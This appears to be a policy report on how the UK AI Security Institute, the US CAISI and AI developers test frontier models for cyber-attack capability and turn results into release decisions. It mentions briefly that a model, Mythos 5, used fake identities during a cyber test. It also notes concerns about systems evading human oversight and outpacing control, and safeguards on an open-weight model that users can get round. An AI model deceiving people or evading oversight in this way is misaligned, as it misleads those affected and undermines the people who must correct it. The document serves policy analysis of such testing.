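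In early 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers. It now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and that the leading laboratories have let it test their models voluntarily. Developers have a reason to cooperate because the institute's money and expertise have made it useful to them, but they remain free to stop.

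### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. The institute grades them by difficulty and gave models an average of five runs at the harder ones, with up to 50 million tokens per run. No model could complete the expert challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

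A challenge of this kind tests a single skill, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. The second test therefore used The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which runs from reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. Mythos Preview had 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

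Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on computer systems that control industrial equipment. The institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, which left its ability to attack industrial controls largely untested.

The results are strong evidence that the model could complete such an attack, but only weak evidence of how often it would. By the exact binomial method, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The model was also still making progress when it reached the token limit, and the institute expected it to do better with a higher limit.

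The institute also listed ways its simulations were easier to attack than real networks. They lacked active defenders and common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had explicitly told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had such access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It planned to build simulations with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusion, partly because undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

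In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time if both versions were equally capable. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that test before. Anyone who had relied on the April failure on Cooling Tower to decide how to release the model would have needed to reconsider within weeks.

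### What a release decision would still have needed

The April report contains no recommendation on whether Anthropic should release the model. Its results could not have settled the matter either, because an authority making that decision would have to answer questions that the results do not resolve.

| Question for a release decision | What the April tests showed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
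| Can the model carry out an attack? | Yes, from start to finish on one undefended simulated network | Whether it could get past active defenders |
| Does it add to what attackers already have? | It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model | How much more damage real criminals would do with it |
| Would safeguards prevent misuse? | The published tests did not measure this | How often refusals, filters and monitoring would stop an attacker |
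| Who would use it, and how often? | Outside the scope of the tests | The number and intentions of users under each form of release |
| How much would defenders gain? | Not measured, though the institute noted that the same skills help defence | Whether defenders would repair weaknesses before attackers found them |

The second row comes closest to measuring marginal risk, but six extra steps on a simulated network cannot be converted into a number of extra break-ins on real ones. In its early work, the institute compared language models with web search as sources of help for potential attackers. It found that the two often provided much the same information, although a model could sometimes coach a user through a problem. A similar comparison for Mythos Preview would have had to cover people with different levels of skill, since an expert and a beginner would gain different things from it.

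The limits could also support opposite decisions. A cautious official might argue that success against an undefended network is alarming enough, because many small firms, schools and clinics have weak defences. Another might reply that the attacker first needs a way in, and that a restricted release to security teams would help those same organisations. The test results are relevant to both arguments but do not settle which should prevail.

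### What the findings led to

The institute addressed its practical advice to potential victims, urging organisations to install security updates, control who can access their systems, and keep thorough logs. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked this warning to AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable of cyber attacks than any model AISI had tested before.

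Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in late April that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited another AISI result. The length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the latest models were well ahead of that trend.

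On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham repeated this to a parliamentary committee and argued for an agreement among the G20 countries, whose summit he will host in 2027.

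AISI's findings informed warnings to businesses and reached the prime minister, who used them to argue for international rules, so the criticism that they have no consequences is too sweeping. But none of this required a developer to change or delay a release. How much that matters depends on the danger. If a model is good at finding weaknesses in other people's software, an early warning lets those people fix some of the weaknesses, whatever the developer decides. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, outsiders have much less to fix, and the warning is of little use unless the developer acts on it.

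### The dispute over access in September 2026

The main argument for a tester without power over release is that companies have less to fear from it. A developer that risked losing its launch over a bad result might refuse access, share as little as the law allowed, or tune its model to the test. A tester that can't impose penalties can ask for unfinished models and discuss faults frankly while there is still time to fix them. It can also choose tasks for what they reveal about a model, without having to defend each one as a legal pass mark. For example, if completing both simulations had meant failing a legal test, the April version of Mythos Preview would have passed and the May version would have failed, though users would have known both by the same name.

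The record broadly supported this argument until September 2026. Anthropic then left AISI out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the House of Commons (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

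On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan. A senior US official said the US would test the models first "because they're American companies", and told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

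The American position has some logic, because a laboratory that tests an unreleased model is also one of its first users, and a model that can break into networks is sensitive even when an ally has it. But the policy delays a second opinion from AISI. Once a model is on sale, AISI can still warn the public about it, but the developer can no longer use AISI's findings to decide whether to launch.

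The restriction did not last long. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report from 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

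The episode weakens the argument that a tester keeps its access by having no power over release. AISI could not block any launch, yet it lost access because a foreign government had more influence over the companies. A British law would have only partly helped. Parliament could require AISI to test a model before a company offers it to British customers, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to them. The law would give AISI a stronger claim to access for models on sale in Britain, though an American developer might then face conflicting demands from two governments.

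Relying on a company's goodwill may also affect what a tester is willing to publish. In July, AISI had reported that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 and did not link the decision to those findings. The White House policy is enough to explain the decision without retaliation. Still, staff at an institute that needs the company's next model have a reason to hesitate before embarrassing it. AISI's blunt letter in November suggests the dispute had not silenced it, but that letter was about the whole industry, and criticising a single supplier is harder.

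The institute can also be candid with ministers without being open with Parliament. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Proposals for legal powers

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. This would make the institute more independent of ministers but would not necessarily give it a say over releases. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Burnham should now deliver the manifesto promise because the dangerous capabilities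 that were hypothetical in 2024 have arrived.

A parliamentary committee has also put pressure on the government. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In late September, Narayan himself said that testing was not enough and that countries had to strengthen their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

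The government's plans of 12 October are more modest than the manifesto. The government will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. It will also consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. The main measures do not give AISI the right to demand a model or the power to block one. Narayan told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. This leaves each company to judge whether its controls are adequate.

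In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws protecting children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed inspectors who could enforce them. AISI, by comparison, has a hundred experts but no law on the release of AI models for them to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say that he would give the institute an enforcement role.

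*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should reach and which risks they should address. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Part of the difficulty is that these calls combine two powers. One is a legal right to test models before they are sold in Britain, which would make access less dependent on goodwill, and AISI could remain a research body. The other is a power to stop a release, which would require somebody to decide what result is bad enough. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant deciding whether 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts on an undefended network were too many.

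## The US testing centre CAISI: measurement, publication and independence

The United States also tests unreleased models through a government body that cannot stop their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of NIST, the standards institute that wrote the authorization procedure for federal computer systems. CAISI has far less money than AISI, and in 2026 the Trump administration intervened in who led it and what it published.

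### Why the testers work in a standards institute

NIST measures things and writes standards but leaves enforcement to others. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page on its AI work that was retitled in 2026, lists research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of good practice. A NIST standard gains force when somebody else requires it. Since 1995, NIST has run a programme that validates cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, against a federal standard called FIPS 140. Jake Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) credits federal purchasing with turning that programme into a market for trustworthy encryption.

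Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, under an executive order from President Biden. An executive order can give an existing agency new work, but new powers over private companies generally require an act of Congress. The new body therefore had to rely on cooperation, and companies had less to fear from a standards institute than from a regulator. More than 200 organisations joined its consortium at launch, working on subjects such as child safety, defence against biological threats and ways to trace synthetic media. Taylor considers the consortium a success but thinks the government should have placed the testers inside and alongside the leading laboratories. The small team had neither the money nor the access to work that way.

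CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its task, according to NIST (2024), was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines to help accelerate safe AI innovation. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, and that June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in federal policy, from aligning AI with human values towards security concerns such as cyberattacks.

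In autumn 2026 CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains. Because the executive branch founded and re-founded the centre, an administration can rename it, redirect it or stop it from publishing without Congress's approval.

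### What the agreements with developers allow

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading companies. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three of these companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

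NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the centre evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Results from those versions do not show how well the released model would resist misuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

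The announcement mentions no power to delay or forbid a release, no threshold that a model must stay below, and no duty for developers to act on findings. It says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* said in its headline that the administration would review models "ahead of public release". The timing is accurate, but many readers will assume that a review before release can end in a refusal. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) matched the agreements more closely by using the word "evaluate".

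### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI has published reports on only a few models, most of them Chinese. It tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. DeepSeek had already released the weights, so CAISI could run the model on cloud servers without the company's help. No release decision depended on the results.

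NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the results. Two were not public, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The other is a restricted version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. For cybersecurity, CAISI used 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of science questions to rule out errors in its set-up. This check would have caught a failure like the SecEval run in which the scoring program graded error messages.

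| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
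| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | All five | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

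p*ᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

CAISI fitted this equation to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and scaled the ability scores so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than 12 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, the equation would predict that GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and so concluded that DeepSeek was that far behind the frontier.

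That figure depends on how the fields are weighted. CAISI weighted all five equally, though DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test and trailed it by 39 points in cybersecurity. A different weighting could produce a longer or shorter lag, and a buyer interested in one field would do better to read that row of the table.

The cybersecurity figure is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated its results on the rest. CAISI limited each model to a million weighted tokens on these challenges and on PortBench. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on its own capture-the-flag tests, so CAISI's scores may understate what the models can do.

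Nearly every sentence in CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 states a measurement or explains how CAISI made it. Readers can also use one finding to judge how far to trust DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, but CAISI's tests, including the non-public ones, showed that V4 was further behind.

In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI comes closest to giving advice when it calls the model "more cost efficient than other models of similar capability", which a purchasing manager might take as a recommendation. The comparison is narrow because only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, was similar enough in ability and price to qualify, and CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI does not recommend buying or avoiding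 the model, and the report contains no tests of safeguards or data security, which such advice would need.

CAISI had gone further in 2025, in its first report on DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The summary warns that security weaknesses and censorship "may pose risks to application developers, consumers and U.S. national security". A test can show that a model is easy to manipulate or repeats propaganda, but concluding that this endangers national security also requires a judgment about who will use the model and for what. The summary also lists adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged, although popularity doesn't measure how well a model works. A company would reasonably take the summary as a warning against the product.

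News coverage of the 2026 report was more restrained. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* attributed the eight-month figure to CAISI's aggregate measure. In the Korean outlet Digital Today, Jinju Hong also led with that figure and added that CAISI had judged the model the best from China. Both articles presented the result as a ranking, which is fair.

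### The pause in public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order, which set up a classified testing process led by the National Security Agency. It also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writes that the instruction intensified the same argument across Washington.

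Objections came from both parties. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials, the national cyber director and the head of science policy, asking the administration to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He copied the treasury, commerce and homeland security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the National Security Agency, and his office published the letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued, largely on commercial grounds, that good public research helps American developers of models and benchmarks compete, and that more industries will need it as they adopt AI.

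CAISI published again on 17 July, releasing an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison, though it seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. The full assessment adds that users who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards.

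Six days later CAISI and AISI published a joint report on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack once in 10 attempts. On a separate benchmark of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most serious result, while the best American models did so for 20 weaknesses on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

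Unlike the DeepSeek report, the Kimi K3 report came out before the developer had to make a final decision about releasing the model's weights. It was published on 23 July, when Moonshot had already put the model into service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The report contained evidence relevant to that decision, but the two institutes gave no view on whether Moonshot should release them.

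In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain the reported block on model assessments. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) adds that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject its 2025 DeepSeek report had covered.

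The centre continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press still wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But every model assessment on the list since June concerns a Chinese model. The accounts of the pause rest on unnamed sources, so its exact terms are unknown. The pattern suggests that officials held back reports on American models and allowed reports on Chinese ones.

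### Directors, money and the White House

The centre's leadership changed repeatedly over the same months. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. It also reports that in May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements without explanation. Chris Fall, the next director, left after a few months. The Associated Press says he resigned, while Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House forced him out. The head of NIST has since also been the centre's acting director.

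On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the news agency that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts at such institutions would serve the public. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

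The second view has some merit. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give it more. A White House office can also get results that a unit of NIST cannot. In September, one persuaded two developers to temporarily withhold new models from AISI. The 1983 committee's worry about separate assessors being unresponsive applies most strongly to a tester that nobody in power consults.

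But the centre can have access to decision-makers without giving them control over its findings. NIST's procedure for federal computer systems protects an assessor's original findings from changes. An informal reporting line has no comparable protection and may leave no record of what officials asked for. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the centre's results. The events of April and June are a stronger reason for concern than the reporting line, because they show that the administration was willing to remove a director within days and to hold back finished work.

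### Why publication and independence matter without a veto

CAISI has no power over model releases, so its findings matter only if somebody else acts on them. When it reports privately, the developer or an official can act on them. When it publishes, a hospital choosing software can use the results, other researchers can look for mistakes, and readers can check a developer's claims, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Readers can also ask why a company released a model after a worrying result, which puts some pressure on the company's release decisions.

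The usual objection to publishing tests is that it teaches attackers and developers what to evade. Taylor answers that cryptographers settled this long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison only partly holds, because a good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows it, while a benchmark loses much of its value once its answers enter a model's training data. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI reached a workable compromise by publishing the scores and describing the methods but keeping the PortBench tasks private. Details of an unfixed software weakness should also stay secret, but the case for secrecy is weaker for the overall capability of a model already on sale.

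CAISI's independence matters because outsiders usually cannot repeat its tests. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and check CAISI's findings, but only a small group can test an unreleased American model with its safeguards removed, so readers have to trust the testers. Selective publication can undermine that trust even if every published number is correct. If the centre publishes safeguard failures only for Chinese models, a foreign government or company cannot tell whether American models did better or officials withheld the results.

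The centre has continued its work on standards through these disputes. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", which here means how far AI improves people's performance, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An uplift study typically compares how well people do with an AI system and how well another group does with only ordinary tools. This comes closer to measuring marginal risk than the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation, which tested models working alone, although volunteers in a study may differ from real attackers.

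Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027. Developers can ignore the final version unless a buyer or regulator requires it, as federal agencies did with encryption. The centre already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI that agencies buy. Under that agreement, a test result could inform an agency's own decision about whether to use a model.

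## How AI developers turn test results into release decisions

The company that built a model decides whether anyone else can use it, whereas a government agency that buys AI decides only about its own use. Most leading developers make this decision under a safety framework, a document that sets thresholds in advance and promises protections for models that cross them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share capability thresholds, security for model weights and limits on deployment. They differ more in who makes the release decision and whether anyone can block it.

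### Who decides, and who can refuse

| Company | Tests | Reviews | Decides | Can block or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own experts, with some outside testers | Other staff, and sometimes outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | Its own staff, with some outside testers | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The board |
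| Google DeepMind | Its own staff, with some outside testers | An internal governance body | An internal governance body | Nobody else named |
| Amazon | Its own staff and hired specialists | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Nobody else named |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the most detailed procedure. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff first run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard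 against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or proposes stronger protections.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", much as an authorizing official does for a federal computer system. The advisory group that examines the evidence has no veto. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's safety committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

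Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts write a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The officer's duty to approve deployment decisions could amount to a veto, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two.

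Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to represent the public interest, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the argument relies heavily on marginal risk. This extra approval is sensible because a developer can nearly always point to a less careful rival to support such an argument.

Amazon's process is shorter. Its staff and outside specialists test the limits of a model's abilities, then test its safeguards separately. If the model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president who runs the group that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and review how well they worked as part of a "go/no-go decision", and Amazon's framework gives nobody outside management a vote.

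Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and allows general release only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate. Neither Amazon nor Google DeepMind names a single executive who accepts the residual risk, so an outsider would find it harder to identify who was responsible for a mistake there than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

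### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

A threshold constrains a company most when crossing it has an automatic consequence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, promised that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone.

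Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Every developer can make the same argument, however, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

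Anthropic kept a conditional version of the promise. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that could automate AI research, it will delay that model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. But Anthropic expects that it will often not know whether either condition applies. OpenAI's framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

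In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. Its reason was that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. By 2026, it had also stopped listing the exact protections required at future levels. These changes make its policy easier to adapt to unexpected evidence, but leave more to the judgment of the people who want to release the model.

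### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but no threshold in its policy prompted this decision. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision that took effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement, clarified that the company could pause development whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

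Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme it announced in *Project Glasswing*. In that announcement, the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown weaknesses in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. AISI's tests, in which the model took over a simulated company network, supported the claim that its abilities were unusual.

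Anthropic chose to share the model with about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It could instead have sold the model to everyone with its existing safeguards, kept it inside the company, or waited until it had better safeguards. Participants were to use the model defensively, to look for weaknesses in their own products and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, and promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days. It planned to release models of similar ability more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

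The tests gave Anthropic a reason for caution, but the case for this arrangement also depended on other judgments. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, so keeping the model inside the company would have wasted time that defenders could use. It had to trust the participants to control access and repair weaknesses faster than attackers could find them. It also had to decide whose software to protect first. Starting with the makers of widely used products helps their customers too, but a small supplier of hospital software would have to wait.

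TechCrunch reported at the time that critics suspected Anthropic of restricting access to Mythos Preview for commercial reasons, to steer large customers into contracts and to prevent competitors from training cheaper models on its answers. A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell is also effective advertising for its abilities. Large models are also expensive to run, so a company short of computing power has a reason to limit the number of users.

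These motives are plausible and compatible with a sincere concern about safety. AISI's results make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented, because AISI had no product to sell. The results do not show that Anthropic chose the right participants, or that it would have made the same choice if a restricted release had been bad for business. An outside body with access to the company's deliberations could have examined those questions. Anthropic did not need such a body's approval for its list of participants, although in June the US government forced it to withdraw two later models.

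### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

Later that year OpenAI had to decide what to do with a model with similar abilities, and its framework did contain a threshold for them. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI wrote this in 2025, it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

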